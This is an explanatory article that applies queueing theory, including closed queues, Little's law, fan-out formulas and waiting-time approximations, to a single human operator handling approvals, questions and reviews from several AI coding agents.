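# Queueing models of AI agents waiting on a single human operator

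## What is being modelled when agents wait for one person?

Queueing models of AI agents describe one person running several agents, each of which stops from time to time for an approval, an answer or a review. If the person is busy with one agent when another stops, the second agent sits idle. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, had a model for this long before AI agents existed. In that model, the person is a server and the stopped agents are customers in line. The model relates the amount of work that gets done to three quantities that anyone can measure: how many agents there are, how long each works alone, and how long the person needs for each stop.

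### One hour with three agents

Suppose a developer has three coding agents running at nine o'clock, each on its own task. The times below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

At 9:05 agent A stops to ask whether old customer records should keep their format, which its instructions don't specify. The developer turns to it at once. At 9:08 agent B finishes its task and needs a review before it can start another, but it waits two minutes because the developer is still replying to A. At 9:13 agent C stops to ask permission to run a command that deletes a database table. The developer is reviewing B's code by then and gets to C at 9:20.

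| Agent | Reason for stopping | Stops | Developer starts | Developer done | Waiting (min) | Handling (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | question | 9:05 | 9:05 | 9:10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | review | 9:08 | 9:10 | 9:20 | 2 | 10 |
| C | permission | 9:13 | 9:20 | 9:23 | 7 | 3 |
| A | question | 9:30 | 9:30 | 9:36 | 0 | 6 |
| B | permission | 9:33 | 9:36 | 9:40 | 3 | 4 |
| C | review | 9:45 | 9:45 | 9:53 | 0 | 8 |

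Each agent repeatedly runs until it blocks, waits if the developer is busy, and resumes once the developer has dealt with its request. In queueing terms, the developer is the server (from here on, the *operator*) and a *blocked agent* is a customer. An agent arrives when it blocks, is served while the operator works on its request, and departs when it resumes running.

*Handling time*, S, is the average time the operator spends on one request. It covers everything from turning to the agent until the agent moves again: reading, deciding, typing and, after a review, writing out the next task. In the table it comes to 36 minutes over six requests, or 6 minutes. *Waiting time* is the idle time before the operator starts, on average 2 minutes. *Run time*, Z, is the average time an agent works alone between two needs for the operator. Three agents have 180 minutes between them in an hour; they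 spent 48 of those blocked and 132 running, which makes 22 minutes of running per request. (This treats the hour as one that repeats, so that a run cut off at ten o'clock joins up with the one that was under way at nine.)

*Utilization* is the share of the operator's time spent handling requests, here 36 minutes in 60, or 60 per cent. *Throughput* is the number of things done per unit of time, and it depends on which things are counted. The operator handled six requests in the hour, but only two were reviews of finished tasks. If agents ask more questions, the number of requests handled rises, but the number of finished tasks reviewed may not.

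The agents lost 12 minutes to waiting although the operator had nothing to do for 24. Some requests simply came close together.

### Little's law

In any system that is stable over the long run, the average number of customers present equals the throughput multiplied by the average time each one spends there, whatever the pattern of requests. John Little proposed this relation in 1961, according to *Queueing Models*, a history of the field from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

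In the table, each request blocked its agent for 8 minutes on average, 2 waiting and 6 in handling. Throughput was six requests in 60 minutes, or 0.1 per minute, so Little's law gives an average of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 blocked agents. A direct count gives the same average, since 48 agent-minutes of blockage over 60 minutes is 0.8.

The two counts agree because both add up the same 48 minutes, one request by request and the other minute by minute. They match exactly because no agent was blocked at nine or at ten. If an agent had been blocked at either time, the counts would differ slightly, and the difference would shrink as the record grew longer. The argument holds however irregular the requests are and whichever agent the operator takes first.

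The law also works on parts of the loop. For the operator alone it gives 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 requests in handling on average, which is the utilization. For the waiting line it gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 agents, and for the agents at work 0.1 × 22 = 2.2. These add up to three, as they must. Holtman and Gunther (2008), in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, use this sum to get the throughput of the whole loop. Write N for the number of agents, X for the throughput in requests and R for the average time a request keeps an agent blocked, waiting and handling together. The agents at work number ZX and the blocked ones RX, so N = ZX + RX, and therefore

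X = N / (Z + R).

With the figures from the table, X = 3 / (22 + 8) = 0.1 requests per minute, or 6 an hour. If no agent ever waited, R would be only the handling time of 6 minutes, and throughput would be 3 / (22 + 6) per minute, or about 6.4 requests an hour.

A developer can't use the formula alone to predict the effect of adding a fourth agent. Even if N, Z and S are known, the formula is one equation with two unknowns, X and R. A second relation has to come from assumptions about how irregularly the requests arrive and how much their handling varies.

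### Closed and open queues

While B waited for its review it sent the operator nothing else. This sounds trivial, but it decides which branch of queueing theory applies.

*Open Versus Closed* (Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter, 2006) defines closed and open computer systems. In a closed system, a fixed number of users each submit a job, wait for the response, think for a while and submit the next, so a new job arrives only after an earlier one is complete. In an open system, jobs arrive regardless of whether earlier ones are complete, and there is no limit on how many can be present at once. A fixed set of agents that can't continue without the operator forms a closed queue.

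Such a queue limits itself because blocked agents send no new requests. When all three agents are running, with an average run time of 22 minutes, the operator can expect a request about every 7 minutes. When two are blocked, the expected gap is 22 minutes, and when all three are blocked, no requests can arrive. The queue therefore never holds more than three agents, however slow the operator is. In an open queue, requests keep arriving from outside however long the backlog is. If eleven arrive each hour and each takes 6 minutes, the operator can finish only ten, so the backlog grows by one an hour while that rate continues.

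Agents send no new requests while they wait, which keeps the operator's backlog from growing without limit but leaves the agents idle. Their delays are also correlated. Dorsman, Boxma and Vlasiou (2013), in *Marginal queue length approximations for a two-layered network with correlated queues*, consider two machines that share one repairer. They point out that when one machine is down for long, its repair is probably taking longer than usual, and the other machine is then more likely to break down in the meantime. In the table, for example, C waits through the last 7 minutes of B's ten-minute review.

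Schroeder and colleagues measured how much the choice between an open and a closed model matters in computer systems. They ran a web server, the database behind a shopping site and a simulated auction site under both kinds of load, keeping the jobs the same and adjusting the users' thinking time until the server was equally busy in both. The average response time in the open system could be ten or more times that in the closed one, and a considerable gap remained even with a thousand users in the closed system. With only a handful of agents, the gap should be wider still. An open-queue formula will therefore usually overestimate the waiting time for one developer with a few agents.

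The open model fits some arrangements better. Suppose fifty developers and their agents send changes to one security specialist's review inbox. When the inbox is full, the developers work on something else and keep sending changes, so the arrival rate barely depends on the length of the queue. Something similar happens when a single developer's agents take a new task from a list as soon as they hand in the old one. Finished work can then pile up for review without limit, but no agent is blocked.

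What Schroeder and colleagues call a partly-open system lies between the open and closed systems. Users arrive from outside, and after each completed request a user makes another with probability p and otherwise leaves, so the average visit has 1/(1 − p) requests. This model suits an operator who starts an agent for each new task and closes it when the task is finished. If three in four of an agent's stops are followed by another stop, p is 0.75 and a task brings four requests on average. The system behaves much like an open one when p is small and much like a closed one when p is large.

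### From looms to agents

The closed queue is an old idea. In Norway, Tore Engset had considered a finite source of telephone callers by 1915. According to INFORMS, telephone engineers at first preferred the formulas of his Danish contemporary Agner Krarup Erlang, which were easier to calculate and tended to overestimate the capacity needed.

A weaver in a textile mill tends a limited number of looms, so a model of the weaver's work has to account for that limit. A 1953 paper by Benson, Miller and Townsend treated this case under the name "machine interference". *Nomination and commentary on 'Machine interference'* (2023) explains that they started from a weaver with a single loom, who can attend to every broken thread at once and keep the loom's efficiency very high. With more looms, one may stop while the weaver is busy at another. A few years later, Mack and colleagues studied a repairman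 on patrol in the British cotton industry. In *Applications of polling systems*, Boon, van der Mei and Winands (2011) place that study at the beginning of a literature of perhaps a thousand papers on polling models. In the standard polling model, the server visits the queues in a fixed order and loses time moving between them. A developer who clicks through terminal windows in turn to see which agent has stopped is closer to this patrolman than to a repairman who goes straight to the machine that failed first. Boon and colleagues add that nearly all later polling models assume an infinite outside population of customers, which they consider unrealistic for machine breakdowns.

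In the 1960s researchers applied the same model to computers. Scherr (1965), in *An Analysis of Time-Shared Computer Systems*, studied CTSS, a machine at MIT that many users shared from their own terminals. He monitored it for 112 hours of weekday operation, covering about 80,000 commands. A user was either waiting for the machine or "thinking", which included typing and reading the output. Thinking took 35.2 seconds on average and the processor's work 0.88 seconds, a ratio of forty to one, compared with less than four to one for the three agents above. People were the customers and the machine was the server, the reverse of the roles when agents wait for a person.

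Roboticists later modelled the person as the server again, with several robots as the customers. They call run time *neglect time*, handling time *interaction time*, and the number of robots one person can control effectively *fan-out*.

The textbook version of the model is written M/M/1//N, in a notation that the mathematician David Kendall began. The first M means that run times are exponentially distributed, and the second means that handling times are too. The 1 is the number of servers. The empty place between the two slashes means that any number can wait, and N is the size of the fixed population. With exponential run times, the chance that a running agent will need the operator in the next minute is the same whether it has been running for one minute or forty.

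That is hard to believe of an agent that stops when its task is done, and it was not true of Scherr's users either. Twelve per cent of his thinking times were zero, because a program had issued the next command by itself, and others clustered around seven seconds. His exponential model still predicted the average response times on CTSS very accurately. This is encouraging for averages, though CTSS had dozens of users and a server that did not get tired. Later work has mostly kept to random models. *A survey of the machine interference problem* (Haque and Armstrong, 2007) found a trend away from fixed times in the research since 1985.

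### What makes an agent stop

A coding agent's requests differ from one another more than broken threads do. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists separate notifications for a prompt to approve a tool's use, a background session that starts waiting for the user's input, and a session that finishes or fails. These correspond roughly to three kinds of request.

- **Permission for an action.** The agent knows what it wants to do and may not do it alone. Such requests can come many times in one task. Handling is often a matter of seconds, unless the operator has to find out what the command would destroy.
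- **A question about intent.** The instructions allow two readings, or the agent has found something that the operator did not foresee. These stops are rarer, and the operator has to recall what the task was for before answering.
- **Review of finished work.** This normally comes once per task, or once per attempt. It takes longest, since the operator has to read what the agent produced.

The differences affect even small design choices, such as when to notify the operator. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sends a permission notice once the prompt has waited about six seconds, and an idle notice about a minute after the agent finishes responding. The agent's waiting time starts when it blocks, even if the operator hasn't been notified yet. Six seconds is negligible compared with a ten-minute review, but it can be longer than it takes to approve a harmless command.

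Z and S are averages over the requests the agents send, so they change when the mix of requests changes. Suppose the developer in the example had let the agents run all commands without asking. The two permission requests would disappear, and nobody would check the command that deletes the table. The remaining four requests took 29 minutes in total, so the average handling time would rise from 6 minutes to 7¼, and the average run time from 22 minutes to 33. The operator would still have more time left over, because each finished task would take 14½ minutes of their time instead of 18.

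## How many agents does it take to keep one operator fully busy?

Calculating the throughput X from X = N / (Z + R) requires knowing the blocked time R, but X has two upper limits that hold however irregular the requests are. One follows from the fact that a request blocks an agent for at least as long as the operator takes to handle it, and the other from the fact that the operator can handle only one request at a time.

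### Two limits on throughput

If no agent ever waits, R equals S, and N agents together send N / (Z + S) requests per minute. Waiting can only increase R, so throughput can't be higher than this.

If the operator is always busy and a request takes S minutes on average, the operator handles 1/S requests per minute, however many agents are waiting.

The first limit rises with every agent added, and the second stays where it is. They are equal when N / (Z + S) = 1/S, which gives

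N = (Z + S) / S = 1 + Z/S.

This number of agents is the *saturation point*. With fewer agents, the operator must be idle some of the time, and with more, some agents must wait no matter how well their requests are timed.

*Bounds on Performance*, a textbook chapter on computer systems, derives both limits for people at terminals who share one machine. The derivation assumes only that the work a request brings doesn't depend on how many other requests are present. Run times and handling times can otherwise vary in any way. The assumption is doubtful for a human operator, who may take longer to handle each request when tracking more agents.

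### Nine minutes of running, one minute of handling

If each agent runs for exactly 9 minutes and then needs exactly 1 minute of handling, the saturation point is 1 + 9/1 = 10 agents. The operator handles the first agent from 9:00 to 9:01, the second from 9:01 to 9:02, and so on up to the tenth, from 9:09 to 9:10. The first agent finishes its 9-minute run at 9:10, just as the operator becomes free, so no agent waits and the operator is never idle.

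With times this regular, the agents don't need a staggered start. If all ten stop at 9:00, the last one waits 9 minutes, but the operator releases them one minute apart, so they also return at one-minute intervals from 9:10 on.

Adding an eleventh agent lengthens the round to eleven minutes. Each agent then waits one minute per round, and the operator still handles 60 requests an hour.

| Agents | Most requests per hour | Operator busy, at most | Shortest possible average wait (min) | Fewest requests per hour |
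|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10% | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 30 | 50% | 0 | 21 |
| 8 | 48 | 80% | 0 | 28 |
| 10 | 60 | 100% | 0 | 32 |
| 12 | 60 | 100% | 2 | 34 |
| 20 | 60 | 100% | 10 | 41 |

The last column comes from a worst case in the same chapter, in which every agent queues behind all the others each time it stops. A request then blocks its agent for N × S minutes, and throughput is N / (NS + Z). Regular times never produce this, and an operator would come close to it only if nearly all requests took no time and a rare one took hours, leaving every other agent stuck behind it. Ten agents with these averages could bring anything from 32 to 60 requests an hour, depending on how irregular the times are.

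For the developer with three agents in the earlier example, Z was 22 minutes and S was 6, so the saturation point is about 4.7. With four agents, the operator would still have some spare time. With five, the operator needs 30 minutes to handle each agent once, but an agent that never waited would be back after 28, so each agent waits at least 2 minutes per round on average.

### The fan-out formula

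Roboticists reached the same expression by asking how much of a person's attention one robot takes. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich defined a robot's attention demand as IE / (IE + NT), where NT is the neglect time and IE is the "interaction effort", in the simplest view the time spent interacting with the robot. They defined fan-out as the inverse, (IE + NT) / IE. A robot that needs a tenth of the operator's time has a fan-out of ten.

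Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, describe fan-out as one plus the ratio of neglect time to interaction time:

FO = NT/IT + 1.

This is the saturation point, with Z for neglect time (NT) and S for interaction time (IT). In the paper's drawing, three interactions fit into one neglect time, so the operator can deal with three other robots while the first one runs, which makes four in all.

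The "plus one" is easy to omit. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) divides a robot's *activity time* by its interaction time. Activity time is how long the robot makes progress after a command, including any part of the interaction during which it keeps moving. A car moves while its driver steers, so the whole interaction counts as activity and the result is again NT/IT + 1. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so the result is only NT/IT. A blocked coding agent is like the factory robot, so with the times above this version gives 9, which is the number of agents running at any moment while the operator handles the tenth. Danjou's *The Human Is the New Bottleneck* applies fan-out to AI agents and also divides one time by the other without adding one. The difference hardly matters at ten agents, but if running and handling take equally long, omitting the one reduces the answer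 from two agents to one.

Crandall and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound for identical, independent robots. Independent here means that no robot can do another's job or affect how well another performs. Coding agents that edit the same files are not independent, because one agent's change can spoil another's work. The drawing also uses equal blocks of time and includes no waiting time.

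For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues instead test whether each robot can be neglected long enough for the operator to deal with the others. If one agent runs for 4 minutes between half-minute approvals, and another runs for 50 minutes and then needs a 10-minute review, the pair fails the test. The first agent can stop 4 minutes into the review and wait the remaining 6, even though the two agents take up at most 28 per cent of the operator's time. Failing the test is serious for a robot whose performance gets worse while it waits, but a stopped coding agent only loses time.

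This difference comes from how neglect time is defined. A robot's neglect time ends when its expected performance falls below a threshold the designer sets, so a higher threshold means a shorter neglect time and a smaller fan-out. A blocked agent needs no threshold, because it has plainly stopped. An agent that keeps working on the wrong thing is more like a robot. Olsen and Goodrich found that people often stepped in when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, before the robot detected a problem.

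### How well the formula fitted robots

Olsen and Wood tested their version with simulated robots searching a maze. Eight people competed for prize money, each with 18 robots available. The robots had three levels of intelligence but the same controls. If the formula is right, smarter robots should raise activity time and fan-out together without changing interaction time.

| Robot | Average number active | Activity time | Implied interaction effort |
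|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plans a path around them | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |

The values in the last column do not differ by a statistically significant amount between the robots. Olsen and Wood couldn't observe interaction time directly because most of it is thinking, so they used the formula to calculate this column from the other two. The test can therefore check whether the figure stays constant, but not whether it correctly measures the operator's time. When they shrank the display so that people had to scroll, the implied effort rose by 25 to 46 per cent, as expected with a worse interface.

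Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested the formula against observed performance. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, which had to carry objects out of a maze within eight minutes. Teams of four to six robots performed best. Crandall and Cummings measured NT and IT at each team size and calculated fan-out from them. The predicted fan-out rose almost linearly with team size, and it was between four and six only when calculated from the measurements for six and eight robots.

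Neglect time had changed with the number of robots, while interaction time had stayed almost the same. People with only two robots kept redirecting them before the robots needed it, which shortened the neglect periods. People with eight left them alone for longer and sent them deeper into the maze. Correcting the formula for waiting made its predictions steadier, but they were too low. A developer who times two agents and puts the result into 1 + Z/S could make the same mistake, since someone with little else to do will probably interrupt an agent more often.

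### Aiming below or above saturation

Josh Moody's 2026 calculator for coding agents includes a target utilization. For 9 minutes of running, 1 minute of handling and a target of 80 per cent, it gives 8 agents, which is 80 per cent of the 10 that would saturate the operator. This leaves 12 minutes of each hour free for other work. Eight agents will keep the operator busy 80 per cent of the time only if none of them waits. If requests are irregular, the operator will be busy less of the time.

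Moody recommends 3 agents after adding guesses for the time lost switching between them. For the plain formula to give 3 with 9-minute runs and the same target, each request would have to occupy the operator for about 3¼ minutes instead of one. A request that interrupts other work could take that long, but the recommendation depends much more on the guesses about switching time than on the choice of 80 per cent.

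Other designers aim for more agents than it takes to keep one operator fully busy. *Human-In-The-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (Mandlekar, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) describes HITL-TAMP, a system for collecting demonstrations from which robot arms can learn. Planning software moves each arm through the easy parts of a task. When an arm reaches a delicate step, such as putting a pod into a coffee machine, it joins a queue, and a person steers it through that step with a smartphone.

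Mandlekar and colleagues wanted this person always to have work. Let R_H be the rate at which the person completes steps and R_T the rate at which one arm, left to the software, reaches its next step. One arm is with the person, so N − 1 arms supply the queue. They keep up if R_T (N − 1) ≥ R_H, and therefore

N ≥ 1 + R_H / R_T.

Since R_H is 1/S and R_T is 1/Z, the right-hand side is again 1 + Z/S. Crandall and colleagues treated this as the largest team a person could manage, because a robot neglected for too long performs badly. Mandlekar and colleagues wanted as many demonstrations as possible from each hour of the operator's time, so they treated it as the smallest team that keeps the operator busy. They ran six robot processes per operator in their user study. A developer whose idle agents cost almost nothing has a similar reason to treat the saturation point as a minimum, as long as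 extra agents don't slow down the handling.

They also offer a version for people who take breaks, which multiplies the ratio R_H / R_T by the share of time the person is on duty. With 9-minute runs, 1-minute handling and 80 per cent on duty, it gives 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so 9 arms. This version assumes that work piles up during the break and the person then catches up, which is fine for short breaks. It fails for longer ones because it treats a closed queue as if it were open. If the person works for four hours and rests for one, nine arms would have to leave about 27 requests in the queue to keep the person busy for the next four hours, but the queue can hold only nine, one for each blocked arm.

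### From requests to finished tasks

So far the limits count requests, and an operator usually cares about finished tasks. Suppose a task needs k handlings on average, counting every approval, answer and review. It then takes kS of the operator's time, so one operator can't finish more than

1 / (kS)

tasks per unit of time. With one-minute handlings and six of them per task, the ceiling is 10 tasks an hour.

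The collection times for HITL-TAMP show the effect of k. Fitting a nut onto a peg needs a person for one step, assembling three pieces for two, and a full coffee preparation for four. Collecting 200 demonstrations took 13.5 minutes for the nut, 30 for the assembly and 78.4 for the coffee. That is about 4, 9 and 24 seconds per demonstration, but only 4 to 6 seconds per human step. Most of the difference in output between the tasks comes from how often each one needs a person.

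The next table starts from 9-minute runs, 1-minute handlings and six handlings per task, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | k | Z (min) | S (min) | Most tasks per hour | Agents at saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Handling takes half as long | 6 | 9 | 0.5 | 20 | 19 |
| Half as many handlings, same total running | 3 | 18 | 1 | 20 | 19 |
| Half as many handlings, each twice as long | 3 | 18 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
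| Agents run twice as fast | 6 | 4.5 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Agents run half as fast | 6 | 18 | 1 | 10 | 19 |

The ceiling rises only if each handling is shorter or there are fewer of them. Combining two questions into one message doesn't help if the longer message takes twice as long to answer. Run time doesn't appear in 1/(kS), so with k fixed it changes only the number of agents needed to reach the ceiling.

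Danjou argues that agents twice as fast "just reach your desk twice as often", which is true only if the operator is already fully busy. If the operator has time to spare, faster agents also get more done. For example, doubling the speed of four agents that never have to queue for the operator raises output from 4 tasks an hour to about 7.

It also follows that a high fan-out does not indicate high output. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be neglected for longer if it moves more slowly. When Olsen and Wood slowed their simplest robot to a third of its top speed, the average number of active robots rose from 0.89 to 2.54, though the robots were no more capable.

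Average handling time can mislead in a similar way. When the agents in the earlier example stopped asking for permission, S rose from 6 minutes to 7¼, which lowered the ceiling on requests from 10 an hour to about 8.3. But k fell from three to two, so the ceiling on tasks rose from about 3.3 an hour to 4.1.

Speeding up one part of a system can lower its maximum throughput if the change also slows the bottleneck. *Bounds on Performance* describes an insurance company that wanted to replace the slow computers at its twenty sites and expected one candidate to perform 1.5 to 2 times as well. The candidate's disk needed 1.9 seconds per request, down from 4.0, but its processor needed 5.1 seconds, up from 4.6. Because the processor was the bottleneck, maximum throughput would have fallen by about a tenth. Tests confirmed that the new machine was worse with roughly fifteen or more active terminals,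 and the company bought a different model. Similarly, a coding agent that writes a change in half the time would lower a saturated operator's output if the change takes 10 per cent longer to review.

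## How much waiting does randomness cause?

In the example with ten agents, the two limits on throughput are 32 and 60 requests an hour. Calculating a single figure requires an assumption about how much run times and handling times vary. The usual assumption is that both are exponentially distributed and that each agent runs independently of the others. According to Sztrik (1985), Benson and Cox solved this model for factory machines in 1951.

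### Solving the closed queue

The developer in the first example has three agents, with a run time of 22 minutes and a handling time of 6 minutes. At any moment, anywhere from zero to three of them are blocked.

With exponential run times, an agent's chance of sending a request in the next moment doesn't depend on how long it has been running. So if n of the N agents are blocked, the other N − n send requests at a combined rate of (N − n)/Z. The operator completes requests at a rate of 1/S whenever at least one agent is blocked.

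Over a long period, the number of blocked agents must rise from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back from n + 1 to n. Write P(n) for the share of time during which exactly n agents are blocked. Then

P(n) × (N − n)/Z = P(n + 1) × 1/S,

and therefore

P(n + 1) = P(n) × (N − n) × S/Z.

These balance equations give each share from the one before. With S/Z = 6/22 = 0.273, P(1) is 3 × 0.273 = 0.818 times P(0). P(2) is 2 × 0.273 times P(1), or 0.446 times P(0), and P(3) is 0.273 times P(2), or 0.122 times P(0). The four shares must add up to 1, so P(0) = 1/2.386 = 0.419, which means the operator is idle 41.9 per cent of the time.

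| Agents blocked | Minutes per hour, model | Minutes in the example hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.1 | 24 |
| 1 | 20.6 | 24 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 12 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 0 |

The other quantities follow from P(0). Utilization, written U from here on, is 1 − P(0), or 58 per cent. Throughput is X = U/S, or 5.8 requests an hour. The average waiting time is whatever remains of an agent's round after running and handling:

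W = N/X − Z − S,

which comes to 3.0 minutes. In the example hour it was 2. The difference comes from the 3 minutes an hour that the model expects all three agents to be blocked, which never happened in the example.

Adding a fourth agent would raise utilization to 72 per cent, throughput to 7.2 requests an hour, and the average wait to 5.2 minutes.

For any N, the idle share is

P(0) = 1 / [1 + N(S/Z) + N(N − 1)(S/Z)² + … + N!(S/Z)^N].

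Sztrik (2004), in *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications*, shows that this equals Erlang's formula for the chance that a telephone caller finds all N lines engaged. A running agent corresponds to an engaged line, and the operator is idle when all N agents are running. Sztrik also gives a shortcut that needs no factorials. If U(N) is the utilization with N agents, then

U(N) = NS / [NS + Z(1 − U(N − 1))],

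starting from U(1) = S/(S + Z). A spreadsheet can do this with one row per agent.

### Ten agents at the saturation point

The next table assumes that each agent runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of the operator's time, so the saturation point is 10 agents. The last column repeats the wait that remains if all times are perfectly regular.

| Agents | Operator busy | Requests per hour | Average wait (min) | Wait with regular times (min) |
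|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 47.5% | 28.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 71.1% | 42.7 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 10 | 83.2% | 49.9 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 91.7% | 55.0 | 3.1 | 2 |
| 15 | 98.0% | 58.8 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 60.0 | 10.0 | 10 |

Randomness adds the most waiting at the saturation point, ten agents, where there is exactly enough work to fill the operator's hour. Because the times are random, the operator is still idle a sixth of the time. With five agents, randomness adds less waiting because two seldom stop close together. With twenty, the operator almost always has a line of blocked agents, so the timing of each new arrival hardly matters, and the 10-minute wait would be nearly as long if the times were regular.

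For a target utilization of 80 per cent, the calculator for coding agents described earlier gives eight agents. If times are exponentially distributed, eight agents keep the operator busy only 71 per cent of the time. Nine agents would raise this to 78 per cent, and ten to 83 per cent.

With ten agents, the average wait is 2.0 minutes, but individual waits vary widely. About 22 per cent of requests arrive when the operator is free. If the operator handles requests in order of arrival, roughly one in ten waits longer than 5 minutes.

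The 2.0 minutes can also be calculated from the queue an agent finds when it stops. Sztrik proves that this is, on average, the queue that would exist with one agent fewer, which makes sense because an agent can't wait behind itself. Nine agents would have 2.02 blocked on average, and each takes the operator an average of one minute. That applies even to the request the operator is already working on. An exponential handling time has no memory either, so this request still needs a full minute on average, however long the operator has been at it.

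### Uneven handling times

Handling times needn't be exponential. Suppose nine requests in ten are approvals that take 20 seconds each, and the tenth is a review that takes 7 minutes. The average is still 1 minute, but reviews take up 70 per cent of the operator's handling time. An agent that stops while the operator is busy will therefore usually find a review in progress, with 3½ minutes left on average. Averaged over both approvals and reviews, the request in progress has 2½ minutes left, compared with half a minute if every request took exactly 1 minute.

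Queueing theory measures this unevenness with the *squared coefficient of variation*, c², the variance divided by the square of the mean. It is 0 for a constant time, 1 for an exponential one and 4 for the mix of approvals and reviews. The request in progress will take another S(1 + c²)/2 on average to finish.

The waiting time in an open queue follows from this in a few steps, if requests arrive at random and independently of one another. A new request finds the operator busy with probability U and then waits S(1 + c²)/2 for the request in progress. It also waits for the requests already in line. By Little's law there are XW of them on average, and they take S each, which makes XWS, or UW, since U = XS. Altogether W = U × S(1 + c²)/2 + UW, and so

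W = U/(1 − U) × (1 + c²)/2 × S.

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s. At 80 per cent utilization, the first factor is 4. If the mean handling time is 1 minute, the same utilization gives an average wait of 2 minutes for constant handling times, 4 minutes for exponential ones and 10 minutes for the mix of approvals and reviews.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies the formula to teams that check work drafted by AI, and shows that a tool can shorten the average handling time and still lengthen the queue. For example, if a reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time with exponential handling times, a tool that cuts the average by a tenth will still make requests wait longer if it raises c² from 1 to more than about 2.5. In the paper's model, the extra variance comes from mistakes that get through review and return as rework. An organization that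 records only average handling times would miss this effect.

Requests may also arrive in bursts. Bartolucci and Vivo mention deadlines, shift changes and product releases as causes. Kingman's approximation, from 1961, covers this case by replacing the 1 in the formula with the squared coefficient of variation of the times between arrivals, c_a²:

W ≈ U/(1 − U) × (c_a² + c²)/2 × S.

The approximation is most accurate when the operator is almost always busy. It gives equal weight to variability in arrivals and in handling times. At 80 per cent utilization, exponential handling times and an arrival variability (c_a²) of 4 again give an average wait of 10 minutes.

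### Why the open formulas overstate the wait

Eight agents would keep the operator busy 80 per cent of the time if none of them waited. Putting 80 per cent into the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the third column below. The last two columns give the results for the closed queue with exponential run times. Sztrik describes a method for this queue that also works with uneven handling times.

| Handling time | c² | Wait, open formula (min) | Wait, eight agents (min) | Operator busy, eight agents |
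|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 minute | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 74% |
| Exponential, average 1 minute | 1 | 4 | 1.3 | 71% |
| Nine in ten take 20 seconds, one takes 7 minutes | 4 | 10 | 2.2 | 66% |

The formula overstates the wait by a factor of 2.5 in the first case and more than 4 in the last. During a 7-minute review, an open queue keeps receiving requests at the usual rate, and the operator then needs a long time to clear them. In the closed queue, at most seven other agents can stop during the review. Unevenness still matters, but part of its effect is idle time for the operator instead of waiting time for the agents.

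The open formula is still wrong when it uses the correct utilization. Fifteen agents keep the operator busy 98.0 per cent of the time, and at that utilization the formula with exponential times gives an average wait of 49 minutes. The true average is 5.3 minutes. It couldn't exceed 14 minutes, because at most fourteen agents can be ahead in the line and each takes a minute on average.

*Waiting time, load factor, and queueing theory*, a blog post that applies open queues to office work, describes a strategy of delegating or automating urgent work until it takes up less than half of a person's time. This is sensible for email and bug reports, which keep arriving while the person is busy. It is too cautious for an operator with ten agents, because the average wait at 83 per cent utilization is still only two handling times.

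The open formulas do suit the cases that Bartolucci and Vivo have in mind, such as customer support, insurance claims and legal review.

### Uneven run times matter less

An agent's run times can vary as much as its handling times. It may run for one minute before stopping, then for forty the next time. This variation often has no effect on the average wait.

Sztrik proved in 1985 that the share of time with n agents blocked depends on the agents' average run times but not on how run times vary around those averages. The proof assumes that handling times are exponential, the operator takes requests in order of arrival, and the agents run independently. Bunday and Scraton had shown the same result in 1980 for identical machines, and Sztrik's proof also covers machines that differ from one another. The table for 9-minute runs therefore applies whether every run lasts exactly 9 minutes or half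 the runs last 1 minute and the other half last 17.

Baskett, Chandy and colleagues (1975) give a more general theorem for whole networks of queues in *Open, Closed, and Mixed Networks of Queues with Different Classes of Customers*. They represent a variable time as a series of exponential stages. For example, an agent's run might consist of an average of 3 minutes reading code and then 6 minutes writing it. Agents never queue to enter either stage, so the average number of agents in each stage is proportional to its average length. Adding the two stages gives a result that depends only on their total average length, 9 minutes.

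The argument does not hold for the operator, because agents have to queue for handling. For a server that takes requests in order of arrival, Baskett and colleagues therefore require exponential handling times with the same average for every kind of request. Approvals that take 20 seconds and reviews that take 7 minutes violate that condition.

If handling times aren't exponential, the spread of run times can matter a great deal. These are the average waits for ten agents, in minutes:

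| | Handling always 1 minute | Exponential handling, average 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Runs always 9 minutes | 0 | 2.0 |
| Exponential runs, average 9 minutes | 1.5 | 2.0 |

If the operator's handling times vary, making the agents' run times regular does not reduce the wait. Making the handling times regular reduces the wait by a quarter, even if the run times vary as much as before. The wait disappears only when both are regular.

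Averages can also give wrong predictions when agents differ in kind. Baskett and colleagues modelled a computer with two kinds of jobs, one of which never had to queue for a disk. When they replaced both with a single average kind, the predicted processor utilization was 4.5 to 9 percentage points too low, because every job now sometimes had to queue for a disk.

### When all agents stop at once

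The insensitivity to run times also requires the agents to be independent, and they often aren't. If the test server goes down, every agent that needs it may stop within the same minute. Ten agents launched together on similar tasks may finish at about the same time. All ten may also be blocked when the operator returns from a long meeting.

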